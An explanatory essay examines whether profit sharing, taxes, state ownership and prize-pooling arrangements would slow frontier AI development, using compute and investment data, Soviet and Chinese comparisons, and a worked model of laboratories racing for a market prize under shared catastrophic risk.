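# Whether economic distribution and institutional choices affect the pace of AI development

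## What sets the pace of AI development, and what an economic arrangement could change

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They compete with one another and rely largely on investors' money, and their owners stand to keep most of the profit. Under various proposals, a company could promise to give away its most extreme profits, a government could tax the company or own part of it, or rivals could agree to share their profits. People usually argue for such schemes on grounds of fairness, but the schemes would also change what a company gains by hurrying. If companies and governments shared the gains from AI differently, would the next generation of models arrive later?

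Anyone who wants more time for governance has a reason to care whether economic distribution and institutional choices affect the pace of AI development. Since September 2026, that includes the heads of several leading AI companies, who have backed the idea of slowing down until safety research and institutions catch up (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

### Pace and what feeds it

The pace of AI development is how fast frontier capability rises over calendar time. There is no settled way to measure it, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into one index. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering). Models without that feature had gained 6 points a year. Epoch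 AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to about April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. So the clearest recent change of pace seems to have come with a new method rather than a new arrangement of ownership or profit.

The laboratories (the companies, or divisions of companies, that develop frontier AI) have begun to publish their own measures of AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan also noted that this can mislead as a measure of pace because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore look slow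 by this measure while its products improved quickly.

The most visible input to AI development is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar of chips buys has improved by only 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these two increases roughly account for the fivefold growth, though the periods differ. Most of the growth in training compute therefore came from higher spending, and much less came from cheaper chips.

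Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent in a year. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 and more in 2027. Their earnings no longer cover this comfortably. Their combined free cash flow, the cash that remains after investment, fell 70 percent in a year, to about $62 billion over the latest twelve months. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) includes Oracle and finds that the five firms spent $31.8 billion more in a quarter than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta plans to sell $95 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за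 ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

Once companies have to raise money from outside, the cost of capital, which is the return investors require before they will fund a project, starts to limit what they build. When it rises, some data centres no longer seem worth building. Investors are already uneasy. In a November survey cited by PYMNTS, only 16 percent of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may cut back sharply if the investment fails to produce revenue, and that the fivefold annual growth in training compute would then slow substantially.

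The technology giants' budgets are only a loose guide to the laboratories' own position, though. Most AI compute is used outside the frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic have used revenue and new funding to expand their compute faster than the world total. They might be able to keep growing through an investment slump for a few years by taking a larger share of existing compute.

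The other large input is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the two inputs by combining capability scores with data on training compute. It estimates that a laboratory needs about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Bengio and colleagues cite a lower figure, threefold, and say that the studies behind it are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold.

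How much an economic arrangement could change the pace of AI development depends partly on whether scale or algorithms contribute more to progress. In Epoch AI's account, scale dominates. In December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed more. McCandlish said much of the recent gain came from algorithms, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If that is also true of other laboratories, making capital scarcer would slow them less than one would expect from the spending figures.

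But compute and algorithmic progress are hard to separate, since researchers need compute to find and test better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models investment in compute as also driving algorithmic progress. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and derives that capability growth must be proportional to compute growth. On that view, less investment in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. The result assumes that AI cannot set off a runaway improvement of its own software without more hardware. McCandlish expects progress to speed up, even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more algorithmic research. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that many methods help only at large scale, but guesses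 that this would slow a runaway improvement only slightly. The disagreement is unresolved, and it matters for predicting how much any arrangement that works through investors would change the pace of AI development.

Skilled people also affect the pace, because they find the methods and decide which experiments get the chips. AI now does some of this work, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should see how much, along with how each laboratory allocates its compute. Allocation matters because, as Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the same chips can be used to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, so a laboratory can slow down without giving up any chips. The delay may be shorter than one would expect. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a laboratory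 that halves the share of compute it devotes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, reaches the final milestone after 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of compute keeps growing.

Development is a different process from adoption, the spread of existing systems into workplaces and daily life. Bengio and colleagues note that AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. A policy can affect one process without affecting the other. A tax on customers' use of AI slows adoption directly, but it slows development only to the extent that laboratories lose revenue they would have spent on compute. Slowing development does little to help a profession that already faces competition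 from systems on sale.

### Whether more time would help

The case for delay starts with the fact that AI capabilities rise quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Slower development would allow more time for evidence to emerge before governments have to decide. It would also preserve the option of halting later if the technology proves too dangerous, as *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows in a model of a technology that society cannot undo. However, some of the learning in that model comes from building the technology, and restraint slows that learning.

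Delay alone does not make AI development safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. A slower path adds months of exposure to the models already in use without reducing the danger of training their successors, so it is more dangerous if nobody learns anything in the extra months. Safety research can reverse this, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger from every later model. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

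Similarly, legislatures are no better prepared after a year in which they pass no laws. They are also starting from a low base. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary.

But delay also harms people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a system far beyond human ability might prevent. Bostrom compares a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without such a system to about 1,400 years if it cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. With those numbers, launching immediately increases average life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed medical benefit. If the system added only 20 years, the chance of killing everyone would have to be below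 one third.

In Bostrom's model, if safety improves over time, waiting is worthwhile in many cases, though usually for a single-digit number of years at most. If safety improves very slowly, launching sooner is generally better because waiting reduces the risk so little, unless the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all, in which case never launching is best. Waiting also has an economic cost. In Gan's scenario, even the cheapest policy of doing safety research before development costs customers about 4 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

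Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only people alive now. One critic on the forum LessWrong complained that it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the standpoint of existing people is one part of a fuller view and worth working out separately. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 has a personal stake in the calculation, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

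Bostrom and Gan agree more than their conclusions suggest. For both, the value of waiting depends on how fast safety improves during the wait. Bostrom also considers when to wait, and for many settings of the model favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This is a problem for anyone hoping to slow AI development through economic structure, because a tax or an ownership rule affects early and late months alike, and its effect can't be reserved for the period just before full deployment.

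### Why laboratories might go too fast

Even if some delay is worth having, companies may not choose it themselves, because of a market failure. A laboratory that finishes its next model a few months sooner keeps the benefits of earlier revenue and better odds of leading the market, but if its hurry makes a catastrophe more likely, it bears only part of the added risk. If there were three laboratories of equal size, each would choose its speed by counting roughly a third of the industry's potential losses and none of everyone else's. Gan calls the part of the risk that falls on others the hazard externality. It has the same structure as pollution, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists the systemic risks of rapid frontier development alongside environmental pressure on local communities and the displacement of workers.

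Competition makes the problem worse. When a company arrives early and wins business that would otherwise have gone to a rival, that part of its reward for speed adds nothing to the industry as a whole. In Gan's scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get through a period that would last 69 months under a common speed limit.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that take even part of society's losses into account find it easier to sustain a slower pace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe harms every racer equally, whoever causes it, so the risk cancels out of their calculations and deters no one, however large it is. If that model is the better description, making laboratories answer for more of the damage would do little, and reformers would have to change the prize instead.

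### What an arrangement can change

An economic arrangement can affect the pace of AI development through six factors. It will often change several at once, and some changes may speed development while others slow it.

- The size of the reward. If the whole industry stands to earn less, investors have less reason to pay for the next data centre.
- How much more the winner gets than the loser. A laboratory that would do nearly as well by finishing second has little reason to hurry, even when both prizes are enormous. This is separate from the size of the reward, and a scheme can change one while barely touching the other.
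- Who holds the decision. Founders, outside shareholders, a charity's board and a government may all want different speeds from the same laboratory. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, warned investors beforehand that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line that Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes from the filing.
- How many compete. A merger removes a rival to fear, but it also pools chips and researchers, so the surviving laboratory may be able to go faster than either did before.
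- What capital costs. Subsidies and tax breaks lower the return a project has to promise. Caps on profit and the threat of expropriation raise it. Laboratories that can pay for compute out of their own revenue will feel either change less.
- Whether the public consents. Data centres need land, power and permits, and the people who live nearby or fear for their jobs can vote against them. An arrangement that pays those people a share of the gains may win their agreement, in which case fairer distribution would clear the way for more compute and bring the next models sooner.

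## Economies without private profit: the Soviet Union and China

Private profit seems an obvious reason for the speed of AI development, so an economy without it might develop AI more slowly. The journalist Garrison Lovely made the case against the profit motive in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the cover story of the winter issue of Jacobin, an American socialist magazine. Lovely described a conflict of "capitalism versus humanity" between trillion-dollar companies that want more powerful and profitable models and civil society groups whose values often clash with profit. Critics replied that states without capitalism had also rushed to build dangerous technologies, citing mainly the Soviet Union and China.

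### The argument over capitalism and AI

Much of Lovely's evidence concerns how quickly companies react to one another. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, Google declared a "code red", accepted more risk and rushed out a chatbot called Bard over the objections of its staff. Investors liked the new technology, and Microsoft gained nearly $1 trillion in market value in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

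The people who run the laboratories may not care much about profit. One developer told Lovely that these leaders generally expect AI to make money unnecessary, and that they seek profit mainly to raise funds. Their investors then press for profit. If this is right, the market affects the pace of AI development through the laboratories' need for compute, and idealistic founders do little to prevent this. DeepMind's founders, for instance, grew worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away in 2017. Google gave them and their staff higher pay and more stock, and they stayed.

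One participant in the online discussion of the article, who mostly approves of capitalist institutions, explained more exactly why capitalism should advance AI faster. Companies buy chips because they own them and keep the income from them, whether they train models or sell computing services. A central planner could decide to spend 20 percent of national income on computers, but the officials responsible would gain little more than any other citizen. The participant noted that people can use this argument to praise capitalism or to justify restraining it, depending on whether they think fast AI progress is good.

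Erich Grunewald accepted that competition under capitalism pushes companies to hurry and makes safety harder, but doubted that other systems would do much better. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. It doesn't seem to have handled these technologies more safely. Grunewald's examples are the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 1979 anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Grunewald also argued that the Chinese state's concern with security, control, growth and strategic competition matters much more to AI development in China than free-market competition does.

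Lovely replied that governments have more to balance than firms do. A firm that replaces its workers with AI can raise its profits dramatically. A government that does so might gain growth and military advantage, but it might also lose stability and popular support. Lovely added that governments are more likely than firms to pay for reducing the hazard externality. But Lovely also granted that the philosopher David Chalmers, in an interview for the article, had made a point much like Grunewald's, that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build AI as capable as people.

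In another reply in the discussion, a participant accepted that capitalism probably advances AI faster than other systems, but doubted that the difference is large enough to make changing the economic system a useful way to influence timing. The participants seem to largely agree on the direction of the effect but disagree about its size.

The arguments lead to different expectations about a planned economy. If owning the returns matters most, planners would underinvest in new technology of every kind. If security and prestige matter more, planners would move fast wherever the leadership feels threatened and slowly elsewhere. And if governments weigh stability and public support, there should be cases in which a state held back a technology it could have had.

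### What the Soviet state hurried and what it neglected

Soviet leaders badly wanted to catch up with the advanced economies. In 1931 Stalin said that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind them and had to close the gap in ten. Holloway (2019), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, estimates that the Soviet Union may have spent a larger share of its national income on research and development in the 1930s than any other country. Together with Grunewald's figure for 1980, this estimate is evidence against the idea that planners won't pay for technology because they don't own the returns. But the results of this spending varied enormously by field.

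The atomic project is the clearest example of speed. At the end of the Second World War, Stalin decided to invest heavily in atomic energy, missiles, radar and jet propulsion, all of which other countries had developed during the war. Much of the Soviet Union was in ruins, and workers and steel were urgently needed elsewhere. Yet the atomic project, which official documents called "Problem No. 1", employed more than 600,000 people in 1951, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Germany's Erzgebirge mountains.

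The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. It launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and sent the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into space in 1961. By the late 1960s it had reached strategic parity with the United States. Holloway notes that Soviet engineers had help from espionage, captured equipment and German specialists, but still counts the programmes as a considerable achievement.

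Holloway explains that central planning existed so that the party leadership could direct resources to whatever it judged most important. Stalin expected another world war within 20 or 30 years. A leader who believes that has a stronger reason to build a bomb than any shareholder has to build a data centre, even though he won't profit from it personally. The argument about weak personal incentives may apply to ordinary officials, but it doesn't apply to state leaders who think their survival is at stake.

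Priority also protected scientists from the state. In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, won a complete victory over genetics, which badly damaged biology teaching and research. Within months officials were preparing a physics conference to combat "kowtowing" to the West, but the authorities cancelled it a few days before it was due to open. Holloway thinks it plausible that leading physicists warned Lavrentii Beria, who ran the atomic project, that the conference would interfere with the bomb, though no document proves it. In 1952 nuclear scientists did complain to Beria that an article attacking quantum mechanics would harm the project.

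Civilian computing went differently. In the early 1950s Soviet critics dismissed cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Mathematicians from the atomic project helped rehabilitate it a few years later, and it became a broad label for work on computers, information theory and economic planning. Two of its specialists, Anatoly Kitov and Viktor Glushkov, drew up plans for nationwide computer networks. The best known is OGAS, which Glushkov began to develop in 1962. It would have linked computers in factories and government offices so that planners could manage the economy with current information.

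The leadership turned these plans down. At a closed meeting of the party's Central Committee in December 1969, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev argued that information systems were only "auxiliary means", that problems of administration were political before they were technical, and that making decisions was the party's job. In 1970 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, declined to support OGAS in full.

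OGAS, a plan to run the Soviet economy by computer, is probably the best historical support for Lovely's view that a government may hold back a technology for the sake of stability. Brezhnev rejected it because he saw that it would move authority from the party to the specialists, not because of safety concerns. His refusal mattered more than a similar one would have in a market economy, because Glushkov could not take the plan to another investor.

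However, the comparison with the United States does not clearly favour private enterprise, because the American network that grew into the internet began in 1969 with money from the Defense Department. The two governments faced a similar choice, and the American one provided the funding.

Holloway offers several reasons for the wider Soviet lag in innovation. The policy of catching up encouraged copying, and officials tended not to support an original idea until someone could show that Western researchers were working on something similar. The authorities distrusted their own scientists and restricted their travel. The arms race advanced military technology but distorted the rest of the economy, and central planning also hindered new products. In later years, researchers did not have enough computers to analyse large amounts of data.

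Soviet leaders knew about the problem and tried partial reforms in the 1960s and 1970s, with little effect. In the early 1980s they planned a full meeting of the Central Committee on science and technology, then cancelled it. When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, he thought the shift to growth through technology should have come fifteen years earlier. The Soviet Union never overtook the capitalist countries, even in the military field, which had priority for resources.

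The Soviet case fits the second expectation best, because planners moved fast where leaders felt threatened and slowly elsewhere. It gives much less support to Lovely's suggestion that a state would take more care over catastrophic risks. The government restricted public discussion of nuclear power plant safety, and leading scientists and engineers kept assuring people that the plants were safe until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. A government that can stop the public from hearing about a danger has little reason to weigh public opinion about it. The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that progress could be harmless only under the control of reason, and that this required open debate and therefore human rights.

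### China's mixture of state and market

China shows what happens when a government adds its own goals to a market, so it is a poor example of an economy without private profit. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba develops its Qwen models alongside a large retail and cloud business, and startups such as Moonshot AI have raised money from venture investors and the big technology companies. As Grunewald noted, the state provides part of the investment, directs more of it and sets priorities for the industry. China's 2017 AI development plan called for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030.

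The Chinese government does worry about stability. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies offering such services to the public to keep their content in line with "core socialist values". Lovely expected governments to have this concern, but the government has responded by controlling what the models may produce while continuing to encourage companies to improve them.

In late 2026 the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American systems. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, point to China's success with open-weight frontier models and describe their development as endorsed by the government. This evidence weakens claims that the Chinese Communist Party cared less about general-purpose AI than about narrower uses that help it keep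 power, such as facial recognition. Lovely mentioned these claims in 2024 but had not looked into them in depth.

According to Schneier and Sanders, China is encouraging its technology giants to make smaller, cheaper models that companies can train with older chips and that people can sometimes run on a personal computer. The hope is that wide use will bring national influence. This strategy is partly aimed at adoption rather than at reaching the frontier first, but it could also speed up or slow down progress at the frontier, and it is hard to know which. Free models that are nearly as good reduce what the leading laboratories can charge, which leaves them less to spend on compute. They also give those laboratories a reason to hurry, because a model only slightly better than a free one will not earn much for long.

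Several factors besides the Chinese system affect the lag of some months, so its length is not a reliable measure of how much that system slows AI development. American export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to the most advanced chips, which slows them down whatever their owners' aims. The two countries also differ in their supply of experienced researchers. Imitation shortens the lag, because a laboratory that comes second can study its rival's products and published methods and skip many of the failed experiments. Schneier and Sanders attribute the preference for small, efficient models to a different political and economic system, but a profit-seeking company that could not buy the best chips might well make the same choice.

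The Soviet comparison has similar defects. The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States, had just fought a devastating war, and often had an American design to copy. No two countries have the same wealth, chips, scientists and rivals, so comparing countries can't isolate the effect of private profit.

Even with better data, these comparisons would be limited because in both cases the less capitalist country was mostly following a capitalist leader. Stalin's atomic programme was a response to technology that other countries already had, and Chinese laboratories can aim for results that American ones have already achieved. The two cases are reasonable evidence about what would happen if one country gave up private profit while its rivals kept it, but they provide very little evidence about how fast frontier AI would advance if no country had private laboratories.

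### Is competition the real cause?

Some critics blame short-sighted competition in general rather than capitalism in particular. In an online argument over whether companies could ever develop AI safely under competitive pressure, one participant said that capitalism has plenty of such competition, but that a group of socialist states would compete too. Even a communist world government, on this view, would contain researchers and officials competing for funds and prestige. The writer whose essay was under discussion largely agreed, and described capitalism as only the most efficient version of the problem.

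This seems right as far as it goes, but Soviet science is a reason for caution. Soviet scientists did compete, often viciously, and one such contest set Soviet genetics back by years. Lysenko defeated his main opponent, the plant breeder Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison. Lysenko won by promising quick improvements in crop yields, using the political language of the time and avoiding any criticism of collective farming. Nobody properly checked whether his methods worked.

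The pace of development therefore depends on what competitors have to do to win. In the AI market, a laboratory gains customers and investors by having a better model sooner, so competition rewards speed. In Soviet biology, scientists gained power by pleasing the leadership, so competition did not reward speed. The atomic physicists also depended on the leadership's favour, but they had to produce a working bomb, and a test would have revealed any false claim. A state that ended private profit would still have to reward its AI researchers for something. If it rewarded them for measured capability, it might recreate much of the present race within government.

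Another possibility from the same online argument has little to do with economic systems. One participant said that AI developers are in a suicide race that they mistake for an arms race. It can be sensible to join an arms race but not a race that kills the winner, so developers might stop if they understood their situation. The participant's analogy was that chief executives do not poison their employees to raise the share price. The essay's author replied that no one needs to intend the outcome, because cutting corners on safety helps a company in the short run, and renaming the race does not remove that incentive. Both could be partly right. If developers disagree about the danger, those who fear it least will set the pace, and they might work for a government ministry or a company.

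### Reform without delay

Schneier and Sanders also blame much of what is wrong with AI on economic incentives, but they do not want to slow AI development. They distinguish technological problems, such as models that mix up facts, from problems of capitalism, such as who pays for the electricity and who receives the gains. For example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. The same technology allows both outcomes, and market incentives determine which one occurs.

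Their proposed reforms follow from this distinction. They would make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax and redistribute the profits, enforce antitrust law strictly, and require corporations to serve people besides their majority shareholders. They think that proposals to pause research or stop building data centres miss the underlying social problems, and they take China's progress as a sign that any pledge to scale back deployment would be futile. They say they want to steer AI towards public benefit without slowing its improvement.

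Economic reform and the pace of AI development probably can't be kept so far apart. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that market incentives, not the technology, drive companies to constantly retrain models at the largest possible scale. If so, a reform that changed those incentives enough to matter would probably change the pace as well, even if reformers didn't intend it to. Charging companies the full cost of their energy makes each training run more expensive. Strong antitrust enforcement could instead quicken the pace by leaving more companies competing.

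Swiss research funders, universities and supercomputing centres together built Apertus, a language model that has been offered as an example of a public alternative. They trained it only on data they had checked for permission to use, on publicly owned computers that already existed and ran on hydropower. Apertus is good evidence that public institutions can produce a working language model without seeking profit. But it is not a frontier model, so it doesn't show how fast such institutions would move if a government told them to lead the world.

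### State priorities and market pressure

In a market economy, competition can speed up AI development without anyone deciding that it should. Google rushed out Bard because a competitor had moved first. If one company's managers choose to wait, investors can put their money into another, so the pressure is hard to turn off. A planned economy depends much more on a few people's judgement. Once Soviet leaders had decided that the bomb came first, they could assign hundreds of thousands of workers to it, even though the country was in ruins. When they decided against OGAS, its supporters had no other backers to turn to.

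Replacing private profit with state control is therefore a risky way to delay frontier AI, because the result depends on how leaders see the technology. They might hold it back if they see it as a threat to their own authority, as Brezhnev saw OGAS. But the Chinese government has found a way to limit the political threat while continuing to develop AI models, and a government that regards AI as a source of military power has a strong reason to pursue it as Stalin pursued the bomb. In that case, fear of a foreign rival would replace pressure from investors, and the rival would probably notice and speed up its own development.

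Ending private profit in one country would most likely reduce the commercial pressure to develop AI quickly there, but not the pressure from rivalry with other countries. How much this delayed AI development would depend on how much of the current pace comes from companies competing for the same customers and investors, and how much from governments afraid of falling behind.

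## A model of laboratories racing for a prize

In a mathematical model, unlike in a comparison between countries, researchers can vary the reward for winning while holding everything else constant, but they have to assume how laboratories behave. In November 2026, Gan developed such a model of laboratories that compete to lead the AI market while sharing the risk of a catastrophe.

Gan examines how much faster laboratories develop AI when they race than when a single rule binds them all. The paper does not cover redistribution, but its equations include the prize, so anyone can change the prize's size or who receives it and calculate the new speed. An older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed that the value of finishing first can make a developer less cautious. Gan tries to work out how much of the hurry comes from the prize rather than other causes.

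### What a laboratory gains and loses by waiting

The model covers a future "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. These milestones come from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for American regulation. The project's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the first milestone.

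In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a share x of its compute for capability research and keeps that share fixed for the whole period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. The period lasts T months, and a higher x shortens it.

Gan adds up the monthly hazard of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI across the whole period and calls the total H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means 75 percent. Slower research can raise or lower H, because it adds months of exposure but also time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the 5 percent level cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

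The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls when the period lasts one month longer. If V is 1 percent, another month lowers H by 0.01. In the baseline, V is small when laboratories move slowly, because safety knowledge has had years to build up and little hazard remains, but it is much larger when they move fast. A laboratory therefore keeps speeding up until V matches the strength of its private reasons for arriving a month earlier. Gan calls that level the laboratory's hurdle, and a higher hurdle makes the race faster.

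Laboratories have two private reasons to hurry. Money is worth more now than later, at a discount rate of r a month, and arriving before rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning a prize. If no catastrophe happens, each of the N laboratories ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins the prize, worth Π. The prize share, π = Π/(Π + NB), is the fraction of the industry's total value that goes only to the winner. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much a head start helps. The prize goes to a random laboratory if κ is zero, and almost always to the first to arrive if κ is very large.

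With p for a laboratory's chance of winning, its payoff is

U = e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe. It depends on the average H across all laboratories, because each contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard and a catastrophe at any of them destroys everyone's stake.

Suppose one laboratory speeds up just enough to finish a month sooner, while its rivals keep the same pace. The proportional change in its payoff is as follows.

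- Its own H rises by V, so the industry's average rises by V/N. The laboratory loses V/N.
- It collects everything a month earlier and gains r.
- Its chance of the prize improves. When all the laboratories are level, p is 1/N, and a month's lead adds κ(N−1)/N² to it. Multiplying this by Π, and dividing by the B + Π/N that the laboratory expected to collect, gives a gain of κ(N−1)π/N.

The laboratory has no reason to change its speed when the loss equals the gains, or V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the point at which a racing laboratory stops speeding up:

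V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

Now suppose a common rule, a limit on speed that binds every laboratory at once, sets the research share that is best for the laboratories taken together. They all arrive on the same date. A month saved adds the whole of V to the industry's hazard, and it improves nobody's odds, because nobody gets ahead. The only gain left is r, so the stopping point is

V = r

The racing hurdle is higher by (N−1)r, which comes from the hazard externality, plus κ(N−1)π, which comes from the contest. Redistribution can change the second term by changing π.

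### Three laboratories at full speed

Gan's baseline has three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize share of 0.5, which makes the prize three times as large as each laboratory's business. With κ at 0.075, a laboratory one year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level.

The racing hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. The racing hurdle is 33 times as high as the hurdle under the common rule, which is 0.25 percent a month.

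Under Gan's formulas, if one laboratory waits another month while the other two do not, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 percent to about 25.7 percent, which increases that laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75 percent. However, its chance of winning the prize drops by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces the payoff by 2.5 percent, and the delay reduces it by another 0.25 percent. These effects cancel, so the laboratory has no reason to wait. If all three waited the extra month, the probability of catastrophe would fall by about two percentage points and none of them would fall behind the others.

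Racing laboratories put half their compute into research. Their takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule, takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability is 6 percent. The rule is extremely strict, limiting research to 0.06 percent of compute. The laboratories finish within six years only because their compute doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over the period. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best research share would be 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

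Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, which leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. The 69 months are therefore also not a recommendation for society.

### Taking the prize away, or sharing it

A proportional levy takes the same fraction from winners and losers, while a progressive levy takes a larger fraction of larger gains. Government stakes and company pledges can follow either pattern. The two patterns have very different effects in Gan's model.

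The table applies Gan's formulas to several arrangements. The paper does not present these calculations as results about redistribution, although it includes a test with the prize share at 0.25 and a case with no contest. The unit of value is one laboratory's business, so the prize is worth three units. "Outsiders" means anyone who doesn't run a frontier laboratory, including the public.

| Arrangement | Winner keeps | Each loser keeps | Prize share | Hurdle, a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
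|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half of all value goes to outsiders | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half of the prize goes to outsiders | 2.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 5.8% | about 15% | 25 months | 58% |
| Laboratories split half of the prize equally | 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Laboratories split the whole prize equally | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

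A proportional levy does not affect how fast a laboratory chooses to go. Taking half of everything halves both what the laboratory would gain by hurrying and what it would lose in a catastrophe, so the balance between them stays the same. This holds at any rate below 100 percent.

A levy on the prize alone slows the race because only the winner pays it. It takes 1.5 units from the industry and adds seven months to the race, whereas the proportional levy takes three units and causes no delay. The revenue from a levy therefore does not reliably indicate the delay it would cause.

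It also matters who gets the money. When laboratories pool half the prize, the losers have more to lose in a catastrophe, and the industry's total value stays the same. When the same half goes to outsiders, the total shrinks, so the prize share falls only to one third. A levy paid to outsiders would have to take two thirds of the prize to bring the prize share down to 0.25. A proportional levy of 50 percent would be enough if the government returned the proceeds to the three laboratories in equal parts, because the winner would again keep three units and each loser 1.5.

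Of the two ways to redistribute half the prize, the one that slows the race more makes the companies more equal to each other but gives nothing to the public, including workers who lose their jobs to AI. This makes it harder to get both fairness and delay from the same policy.

Still, pooling half the prize achieves almost as much in the model as the best common rule with a one-year limit on delay, and nobody has to monitor how each laboratory uses its chips. But someone would have to collect from a winner who may by then be very powerful, and a laboratory that doubts its rivals will pay has as much reason to hurry as it would without pooling.

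*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also supports sharing the prize, in a model where two racers choose when to deploy a finished system. Each deploys once the system's value reaches a threshold proportional to 1/(1 − 2S), where S is the loser's share of the prize. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize doubles the threshold compared with giving them nothing. With an equal split, the threshold becomes infinite, and neither racer deploys just to be first. The loser's share needed for the racers to deploy at the socially best time rises towards one half as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

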